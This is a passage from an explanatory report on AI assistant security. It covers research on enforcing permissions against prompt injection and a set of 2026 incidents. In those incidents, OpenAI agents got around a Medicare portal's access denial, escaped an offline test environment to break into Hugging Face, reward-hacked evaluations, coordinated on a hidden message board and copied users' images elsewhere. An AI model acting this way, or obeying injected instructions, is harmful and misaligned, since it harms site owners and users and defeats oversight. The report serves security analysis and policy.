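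Customers had much less control over the email fault. They had applied the labels and written the policies as Microsoft advised, but Microsoft's software failed to enforce them. Microsoft correctly stated that access controls remained intact, but the affected customers had set up an additional control to stop Copilot reading those emails at all. Microsoft both wrote the software and was responsible for enforcing the policy on it, so customers depended on Microsoft's testing until they noticed the error themselves. This criticism fits the evidence better than Freestone's broader claim that the episode proves a fatal flaw in how organisations govern AI.

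The email, oversharing and GitHub cases were not failures of the language model. It summarised what the surrounding software gave it, and a more capable model would have summarised the same documents better. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, however, the model helped the attacker by following instructions that did not come from its user. Microsoft could fix the specific routes the researchers found, but Willison criticises the design, which customers can't change except by giving Copilot access to less.

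## Who should enforce permissions, the model or the software around it

Microsoft 365 Copilot checks permissions before its model reads anything, but in the EchoLeak attack a stranger's email could still have made the model send out its user's data. A developer can add a second safeguard by telling the model the rules and relying on it to obey them, or by having software check each piece of data again before it leaves. In experiments, software works better when the rule can be written as a list of who may read what. But strict software checks stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks, and they can't protect a secret that people can infer from documents they are allowed to read.

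### Two users and three documents

An invented company illustrates the options. Ruth is its finance director, and Omar arranges suppliers for its Leeds office. They share an assistant that can search the company's files and send email. Only Ruth is allowed to read a board memo that says the Leeds office will close in the spring. Both are allowed to read a list of leases and next year's draft budget. The list shows that the Leeds lease ends on 31 March, and the budget has running costs for every office except Leeds.

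The company could tell the model in its prompt not to reveal the memo to Omar. It could use permission filtering, which removes the memo from Omar's search results. Or it could label each piece of data with who may read it, and have software check the labels before the assistant sends anything.

| Situation | Rule in the prompt | Permission filtering | Labels checked before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
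| Omar asks what the memo says | Usually works | Works | Works |
| Ruth asks the assistant to email Omar about next year's plans | May fail | Fails | Works |
| A stranger's email tells Ruth's assistant to forward the memo | May fail | Fails | Works |
| Omar asks a question that the leases and the budget answer together | May fail | Fails | Fails |

"Works" assumes that the permissions and labels are correct.

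### Models that are told the rules

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, measured how well models follow role-based permissions when people ask questions about a database. They used two public collections, Spider and BIRD, which pair questions in plain English with the database queries that answer them. For each of 233 databases, they created four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns, and the fourth very little. This produced about 55,000 test cases. A conventional program compared each query with the role's permissions to determine whether the model should answer or refuse.

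The researchers tried three approaches. In the first, a single model received the question, the database's structure and the permissions, and either wrote a query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. In the third, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of correct answers and refusals. These error rates follow from the published scores:

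| Approach | Spider: forbidden requests allowed | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden requests allowed | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (GPT-4o-mini) | 29% | 9% | 24% | 35% |
| Separate check (GPT-4o-mini) | 14% | 11% | 5% | 23% |
| Fine-tuning (Mistral 7B) | 7% | 6% | 19% | 44% |

The fine-tuned model did best on Spider, the dataset it had trained on, and much worse on BIRD, which has more complicated databases and longer lists of permissions. Some smaller models wrote "Access Denied" but then produced the forbidden query.

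All three approaches became less reliable as the permissions grew longer. For the separate check, a score that combines both kinds of error fell from 0.90 with the shortest lists (about 2,700 characters) to 0.69 with the longest (about 22,700). It is less clear which kind of error increased. With the longest lists, the checking model reportedly caught 97% of forbidden requests but wrongly allowed 33% of them, which is contradictory unless the researchers calculated one of those figures for permissions instead of refusals. The main results could contain a similar mix-up, so they are better evidence of how often the models were wrong than of which mistake was more common.

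The study used small or inexpensive models, and the best models of 2026 would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the program that produced the answer key already applied the rules perfectly, and an ordinary database can run the same check. A company therefore gains nothing by letting a model decide whether Omar may read a column of salaries. The case for using a model is stronger for summaries and reports, where software can't easily detect which facts an answer contains. Klisura and colleagues chose databases because they could verify the results, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to free text.

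### Training models to respect permissions

Two studies from 2026 claim to make models much better at following permissions. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 16,000 documents from a medical system, with four roles and four levels of access for each. Without any rules, two small open-weight models revealed restricted information in about 97% of tests. Rules in the prompt reduced this to 9% for the Llama model and 42% for Qwen.

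PERMIT learns a small adjustment for each level of access and applies it to the model's internal activity as the model writes, without changing the weights. Its better version reduced leaks to zero for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. Llama's answers remained about as accurate as with rules in the prompt. When the researchers added attacks, such as a user claiming to be an administrator, Llama leaked in 14% of tests with prompt rules and 1% with PERMIT. They recommend the method as an addition to access control and don't claim that it guarantees security.

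In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out, before answering, which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has and whether they match. Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters refused nearly all unauthorised requests across five sets of tests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on tool use, but by as much as 10 points on a test of general knowledge.

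Fewer than 0.3% of attacks on a test of hazardous knowledge succeeded against each of the three models when users had the wrong permissions. But when users had no permissions at all, the smallest model answered 6.5% of forbidden questions without an attack and 9.1% under the most successful attack.

Both methods rely on software to give the model accurate information about the user's permissions. Chain-of-Authorization also needs a correct label on every document. An organisation that has this information can use it to keep documents the user isn't permitted to see away from the model.

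### Keeping the memo away from the model

With permission filtering, the model never receives the memo, so it can't quote it to Omar. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, built such a filter for 105 invented clinical documents and 24 users. A doctor could open a patient's record only if doctors in general had permission and the hospital had assigned that doctor to the patient. The filter followed a fixed rule and, unsurprisingly, made the correct decision for all 2,520 combinations of user and document. Any later errors therefore had to come from the labels.

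The researchers then replaced the human labels with ones written by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to between 78% and 86% of documents. They did much worse at listing which roles could read a document, getting the whole list right for between 23% and 80% of documents. With these labels, the filter wrongly released between 9 and 64 of the 2,520 combinations, depending on the model, and wrongly refused between 26 and 100.

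Larger models were not consistently better, probably because a document's text often doesn't settle who should read it. The board decides whether the head of personnel may see the Leeds memo, and the memo may not mention that decision. The models' labels were also inconsistent, and labelling the same documents five times changed between 13 and 124 of the filter's decisions. The human labels came from one person, so another expert might have agreed with the models' labels on some documents, but that would not explain the inconsistency. The Pentagon faces a similar problem in its pilot of AI tools that help classify documents, because a reader's need to know also depends on facts outside the document.

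Filtering which files the model can read is not enough, even if every file is labeled correctly. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to email Omar a summary of next year's plans. The filter lets the model read a memo about a planned closure because Ruth is allowed to read it, and the model may then include the closure in its email to Omar, who is not allowed to know about it. This can happen without an attack, and with every file check giving the right result, because the filter does not control where information goes after the model reads it. A stranger could exploit the same gap by sending an email that tells the assistant to forward the memo.

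*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that information can leak at several stages, including storage, retrieval and the final answer. Protecting an early stage isn't always practical. For example, if the software needs a person's name to find the right record, it can't remove the name until after the search.

### Labels that follow the data

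To stop Ruth's email, the software has to track which documents the text came from. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

FIDES gives each piece of data one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trustworthy. When the model combines several pieces, the result gets a combined label. Only people who may read every source may read the result, so the new list of readers is the intersection of the old ones:

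{Ruth} ∩ {Ruth, Omar} ∩ {Ruth, Omar} = {Ruth}

The email about next year's plans draws on all three documents, so only Ruth may read it. Before the assistant sends it, a checker compares the recipient with the label, finds that Omar is not on the list and blocks the email. The second label works similarly. If any source is untrustworthy, so is the result, and the checker can block serious actions based on it. The checker is ordinary code that reads only the labels, so an attacker can't change its decision with clever wording.

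Applied simply, this method blocks far too much. Once the assistant had read the memo, everything it wrote would carry the memo's label, so it could not even email Omar about parking. To avoid this, FIDES can store a sensitive document in a variable. The main model sees the variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the main model needs a fact from the document, a second model without access to tools reads the document and replies in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no.

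A reply of "yes" is too short to contain a planted instruction but may still reveal a secret, such as whether Leeds is closing. The software therefore has to check trustworthiness and confidentiality separately when it decides what the main model may see.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also sets the plan before the assistant reads any outside text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on that work, describes how. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to look up when the Leeds lease ends and email the date to Omar. One model sees only her request and writes a short program to open the list of leases, find the date and email it. A second model, which has no tools, finds the date. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it. Before any tool acts, a policy checks these records and allows or blocks the action.

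An instruction hidden in the list of leases could make the second model return a false date, but it could not add a step to the program. If the program had to look up Omar's address in a document, an attacker could plant a different address there. The policy therefore checks the source of the address as well as the data in the email.

### How well labels work and what they cost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that measures how many tasks an agent completes and how many planted attacks succeed. FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies. Without policy checks, every design that Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so separating the models was not enough by itself.

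The checks make some tasks impossible, because an agent that has read untrusted text is no longer allowed to take certain actions. FIDES hides data in variables, which helps when the checks are on. It then completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, because hiding data makes the model's work more complicated.

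Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports less favourable results from rerunning CaMeL. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Some attacks succeeded when the checks were off. The choice of model and the strictness of the policies may explain the difference between the two papers. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved nearly perfect security without completing fewer tasks.

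Tasks are harder to protect when the agent must read something to find out what to do. Costa and colleagues distinguish these from tasks in which the same steps work whatever the documents say, such as looking up a lease and sending the date. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is the harder kind, because the user has asked the agent to take instructions from data. A label can show that an item came from the app, but not whether Ruth wrote it or would approve of it.

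In the rerun of CaMeL, with the checks off, an attack got past the separation between the two models in two trials. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. *The LLMbda Calculus* also notes that four independently built systems struggled with the same few cases, including a document that tells the agent to make a payment. CaMeL's developers say they never meant their system to stop that. A person paying an invoice has the same problem and has to check with someone whether the bill is real.

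Software also can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested another system that enforces permissions outside the model. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model, so they inserted the harmful actions directly. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of task and attack (3%). Four of them succeeded because the policy had no rule that covered them.

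*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps in CaMeL. The system trusts the user's first message, which may include text pasted from elsewhere. Planted text can still distort the answer the user reads. An observer may also be able to infer private information from side effects, such as how long the program takes to run.

### A secret in two permitted documents

Suppose Omar now asks the assistant whether the Leeds office will stay open. The assistant finds that the lease ends in March and that next year's budget has no running costs for Leeds, and tells him the office is probably closing. Omar is allowed to read both documents, so permission filtering doesn't prevent this. Labels don't either, since his name is on both lists and therefore on their intersection. Omar could have worked it out himself, as Howard Morland did with public facts about the hydrogen bomb, but he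 would have had to open both files and notice that the budget had no line for Leeds.

A rule in the prompt might help here, because it can cover a subject instead of a document. The company could tell the model not to speculate about office closures. But if the assistant confirmed that the other offices were staying open and declined to discuss Leeds, Omar could guess the reason. Sun and colleagues count inferred secrets as leaks, but in their example the attacker asks for facts stated in a patient's record, such as an address, which are easier to protect.

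Changing the permissions is more reliable. The company could keep the draft budget from Omar until it announces the closure, or forbid the assistant from combining the budget with the leases in an answer to him. But someone would first have to notice that the two documents together reveal the secret. A collection of *n* documents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or almost 50 million for 10,000 documents. Staff can't check that many, so they would have to start with their most important secrets and ask which documents might reveal them.

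### Why OpenAI added limits outside the model

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 show why a developer might not rely on training alone. The company tested the model without the product's other protections, using attacks based on ones its red teamers had found. When the private data was already in the context, the model resisted 78% of attempts to steal it through the visual browser. When the model would have had to fetch the data first, it resisted 67%. The second kind of attack succeeded more often even though it requires more steps, which gave the model more chances to stop.

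ChatGPT agent was not clearly safer than the o3 version of Operator, the earlier OpenAI web agent it replaced. According to OpenAI, Operator had resisted 80% and 75% of the same two kinds of attack. ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages, at 95% compared with 89%.

Even a fairly high score gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent and the model resisted 67% of them, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86%. If the model resisted 78%, the chance would be about 71%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose difficult examples, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the risk grows.

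OpenAI therefore restricted what the agent could do. It switched off the memory feature at launch so that an attack could not extract details from earlier conversations. Programs in the terminal could download only images and certain datasets. On sensitive sites, such as banking or email, the agent paused if the user stopped watching.

OpenAI also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before important actions, and in tests it did so before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. That is a good result, but it depends on the model's behaviour, whereas software could require confirmation every time, regardless of what the model does. A search found no equivalent data-theft scores for OpenAI's 2026 agents, so it is unclear how much the models themselves have improved.

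Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June, closes most of the routes by which any data could leave ChatGPT, whereas FIDES tracks which data may go to whom. It turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research, file downloads and network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. OpenAI said at launch that most users did not need it and recommended it for people such as executives and security staff.

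This is easier to build than a system of labels, but it blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. With Lockdown Mode on, Ruth could upload the board memo and ask for a summary, and an instruction hidden in the file would have few ways to send the contents out. But she would have to turn the mode off to use deep research to compare the company's plans with its competitors'. On a personal account or a small business plan, she can turn it off for a single chat, but that chat then loses the protection.

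The protection also depends on which apps an organisation connects. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't automatically switch off every app in a workspace that an administrator manages. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions that write data where an attacker might see it. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, although the app may still supply data an attacker wants. If the administrator allowed ChatGPT to read Ruth's files and send internal email, Lockdown Mode would not stop it from telling Omar about Leeds. Preventing that would take a label on the memo or a careful check by Ruth before the email went out.

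OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode will prevent all data theft, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex has its own controls, including a list of sites it may contact. Those controls matter even without an attacker, because an agent with network access can go beyond its task on its own.

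## OpenAI's agents and the government files they reached in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed files on an Australian government website without permission. Nobody had asked it to break in, and nothing published suggests that an outsider steered it there by prompt injection. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had visited the websites of several US agencies. It says they read only public information from two of these, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

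### The Medicare portal

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament in November. An OpenAI agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance programme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the site denied the agent's request for information, and the agent got around the restriction.

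Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards usual in public models. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI was training or testing it. BOL News says OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. OpenAI's statement refers to an evaluation. In both, software gives an agent a task and scores the result, but only training uses the score to adjust the model's weights. Either way, OpenAI had given an agent with reduced safeguards access to the live internet, where its actions affected real websites.

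The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and obtained a list of files. The agent had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. The medical data were aggregated statistics about groups of people, not individual patients' records.

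OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, personal information or login credentials, or that it had deleted anything or set up lasting access. This is the company's own account, but ministers have also said they don't believe the agent reached personal data, and a website for aggregated statistics is unlikely to hold patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network. The program files and settings may have been more sensitive than the statistics, since such files can help an attacker find further weaknesses.

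The Medicare breach involved little data compared with the 2022 breach of Medibank, an Australian health insurer, in which criminals took personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million current and former customers. The Medicare case attracted attention because of how it happened and how long the government went without knowing about it.

### Eighty-three days without a warning

OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That was 54 days after it happened. The company was reviewing past training and evaluation runs, which Information Age says numbered in the billions, and none of its systems had detected the intrusion at the time. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time.

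The email went to an address that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff check it once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*.

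During the 29-day delay, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a live government website but the agency that could repair it did not, and a criminal could have found the same flaw in that time. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the usual time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The government's systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would examine why.

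The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had apologised and set up an Australian task force to prevent further incidents. On 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI's response had not been good enough.

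### What the Australian review produced

Albanese's government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The public therefore still knows about the files mainly from OpenAI's emails and ministers' statements.

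One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover hacking as well as misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developer's intentions). Albanese went further and said that companies would have to report such incidents, which is currently voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

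It is unclear whether anyone broke the law. Head Topics reports that the agent's access did not breach any current law, while Báo Quảng Ninh's *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI sau vụ* says this is uncertain. The Australian Federal Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested either view. Hacking laws usually depend on intent, and OpenAI says it did not intend the access. The review therefore recommended that officials consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, which could apply to a company even if no employee meant to break in.

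### The US disclosure

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites its agents might have affected. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, by Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, reported that agents had visited SEC.gov, Investor.gov and Census.gov. OpenAI confirmed to them that its models had read publicly available information on these sites during training and evaluation.

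Most of this activity was probably as ordinary as OpenAI says. A company spokesperson called it mostly "routine research tasks" and said its models often treat government websites as authoritative sources, according to CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports*. An agent that looks up a population figure on the Census Bureau's website, for example, is using the site as intended.

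Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage, says that some agents tried to get past protections on websites. At the Census Bureau, agents used tools meant for software developers to reach information. If the bureau offers those tools to everyone, the agents only took an unusual route to public data. Agents also copied SEC data to another website, which OpenAI says it did not intend. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, the disclosure also covered the agents' attempt to hack the Department of Education's website.

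The same disclosure included a leak of private data unrelated to governments. OpenAI found at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere, although its task did not require this. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI accepted that this did not justify the agents' actions and said it was working to remove the images from the outside services that had received them. For these users, the leak may have been worse than anything the agents did at the SEC, because their private images left OpenAI's control.

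### What "accessed government data" can mean

Reports about both countries say that AI agents accessed government data. The phrase covers very different events:

| Website | What the agents did | Was the information public? |
|---|---|---|
| Three other Australian government sites | Read pages with authorisation | Yes |
| US Census Bureau | Read data, partly through developers' tools | Yes, according to OpenAI |
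| US SEC | Read data and copied some to another website | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| US Department of Education | Tried to break in | Unclear |
| New South Wales crime statistics office | Entered a research database improperly | Unclear |
| Medicare statistics | Got around a denial, read internal files and created a test file | Partly |

An agent can obtain public information improperly, just as someone who climbs through a library window to read a newspaper has still broken in. OpenAI's assurance about the Census Bureau and the SEC therefore addresses whether the information was secret, but not how its agents obtained it. An agent can also obtain a confidential file without bypassing any restriction if the owner has left it open by mistake, as with the overshared files that Copilot finds.

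Only a website's owner can say for certain what it meant to publish. OpenAI gives each organisation the details and lets it decide whether to disclose the case publicly. OpenAI expects some organisations to conclude that the information was meant to be available, and others to find a flaw they want to fix. This is a reasonable way to treat victims of a security problem, but it means outsiders cannot tell how many of the dozens of cases resemble the Medicare breach and how many involved only information that was meant to be public.

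Reports disagree even on the number of Australian sites involved. BOL News describes the Medicare portal and three other sites, while Head Topics says the agent accessed three in all. A list of sites that agents entered would leave out the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, although that attempt shows the agent was looking for non-public data before it reached Medicare.

### Hugging Face and the pursuit of a test score

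OpenAI found the Medicare and US incidents while extending an investigation into a more serious one. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment that was supposed to be offline. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They reached credentials, some internal data and test material. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service.

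In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the actions were an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. The agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board. According to Fortune (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the hardest 22% of the test. This fits OpenAI's explanation, though agents would have had little reason to discuss tasks they had already solved.

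Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking. A model that learns by trial and error to get a high score finds a way to get it that the task's designers did not want. Deep research did something milder in 2025, when it found published solutions to its hacking challenges. The agents of 2026 could seek information that nobody had published.

About a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The staff on call that day decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The Medicare breach had happened nine days before the alert. It involved a research task, so stopping the hacking evaluation might not have prevented it. A wider search for agents exceeding their limits might have found it much sooner.

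### A rate from the UK tests

These incidents do not show how often agents exceed their authority, because OpenAI has not published how many comparable runs ended without trouble. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorized, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 4.5% to 14.5%.

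The institute was testing hacking skills on a cyber range, a practice network built for simulated attacks, with internet access and with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. OpenAI says such configurations do not reflect ordinary use of its products. The rate can't be applied to someone who asks ChatGPT about medical spending, because an agent told to attack a practice network has a more obvious reason to attack something else, and the public product has more safeguards. The rate also counts all unsanctioned actions, whether or not they harmed anyone.

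A much lower rate would still matter to a developer because of the number of runs, and OpenAI's review covered billions of them. If one run in a million led to an intrusion, a billion runs would produce about a thousand intrusions.

### Why refusal training does not cover this

Refusal training did not apply because nobody had asked for anything forbidden. A model that refused to look up what Australia spends on medicine would be useless for research. The problem arose later, when a website denied the agent access. A human researcher would normally take the denial to mean they lacked permission, and would stop or write to the agency. The agent treated the denial as a technical obstacle and anything it could reach as permitted.

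Training can encourage agents to get around access controls if the score depends only on the answer. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. An agent that stops when a website denies it access scores zero. If an agent that tries to get around the denial succeeds with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*. If the developer detects intrusions with probability *d* and subtracts a penalty *c* for each one it detects, the expected score becomes *p* − *dc*. Trying to break in then scores worse than stopping only if *dc* is greater than *p*. When nothing detects intrusions during training, *d* is zero and no penalty is large enough. OpenAI may not have scored the Medicare task this way, but it took 54 days to notice what the agent had done.

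A classifier could help if it monitors an agent's actions as well as the user's requests. An attempt to break into a website looks much the same whether it began with a criminal's request or a question about health spending. The biology classifiers on ChatGPT agent already check its calls to outside tools, and similar checks for hacking might have stopped the Medicare agent. But because that agent was internal, it ran without the usual safeguards, which made connecting it to the internet riskier.

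Enforcing limits outside the model is harder here than for a company's own files. A list of approved websites would probably have included the Medicare portal, because it publishes statistics that the agent needed. The public and non-public files were on the same site, and the software that should have kept them apart belonged to Services Australia and had a flaw. OpenAI could have restricted the kinds of request its agent could send, or given it stored copies of public pages instead of the live site. Either measure would have made some research tasks impossible, but a failed research task does much less harm than an intrusion.

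### What OpenAI has changed, and who thinks it falls short

Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI had added precautions to its training environments. It now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this system allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government within 48 hours that an agent had improperly accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office. That is a large improvement on 83 days. But the alarm did not prevent the access, and a single case is little evidence of how many others the system misses.

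In its technical report on Hugging Face, OpenAI also describes changes to how it trains and evaluates models, and says it is centralising its incident response. The company added further protections for user data in training after the incidents with ChatGPT images. It also conceded, according to SiliconANGLE, that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and promised a framework for doing so.

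The lack of a standard helps to explain why OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident at the time. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had been posting on a German wiki, and moderators began deleting their pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The outside researchers who uncovered the posts inferred that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI regarded the posts as another example of misalignment that it had already documented, and handled them differently from a security breach. The Medicare case was both misalignment and a security breach, so that distinction is a poor basis for deciding whom to tell.

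Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to Altman on 9 September to dispute OpenAI's account. He said that new evidence pointed to a larger effort by the agents to evade safeguards than OpenAI had disclosed, and cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. He also objected that changes since the breach had left GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. The UK institute found that Astra has far more control than its predecessor over how it writes its reasoning, which lends some support to his point about auditing but does not show that Astra deceives anyone. Blumenthal wrote before the public knew about the Medicare breach and before Kwon described the new monitoring system, so his letter does not assess that system.

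His complaint about independent auditing has better support. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, but set the terms of their review. According to Fortune, they examined roughly the week of the Hugging Face breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, calls the breach the most significant test so far of how the company is governed. It points out that staff saw agents communicating in May but did not understand what it meant. More monitoring will not help much if the people who receive the alerts decide not to stop anything, as they did on 27 June.

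Metz and colleagues also mention hacks by models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that after the Hugging Face breach his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both this statement and OpenAI's assurances about the Medicare files are companies' reports on their own models. The regulator that Albanese plans would evaluate models independently and could impose penalties. In September, a minister hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of the year, but by November the government had postponed it until 2027.
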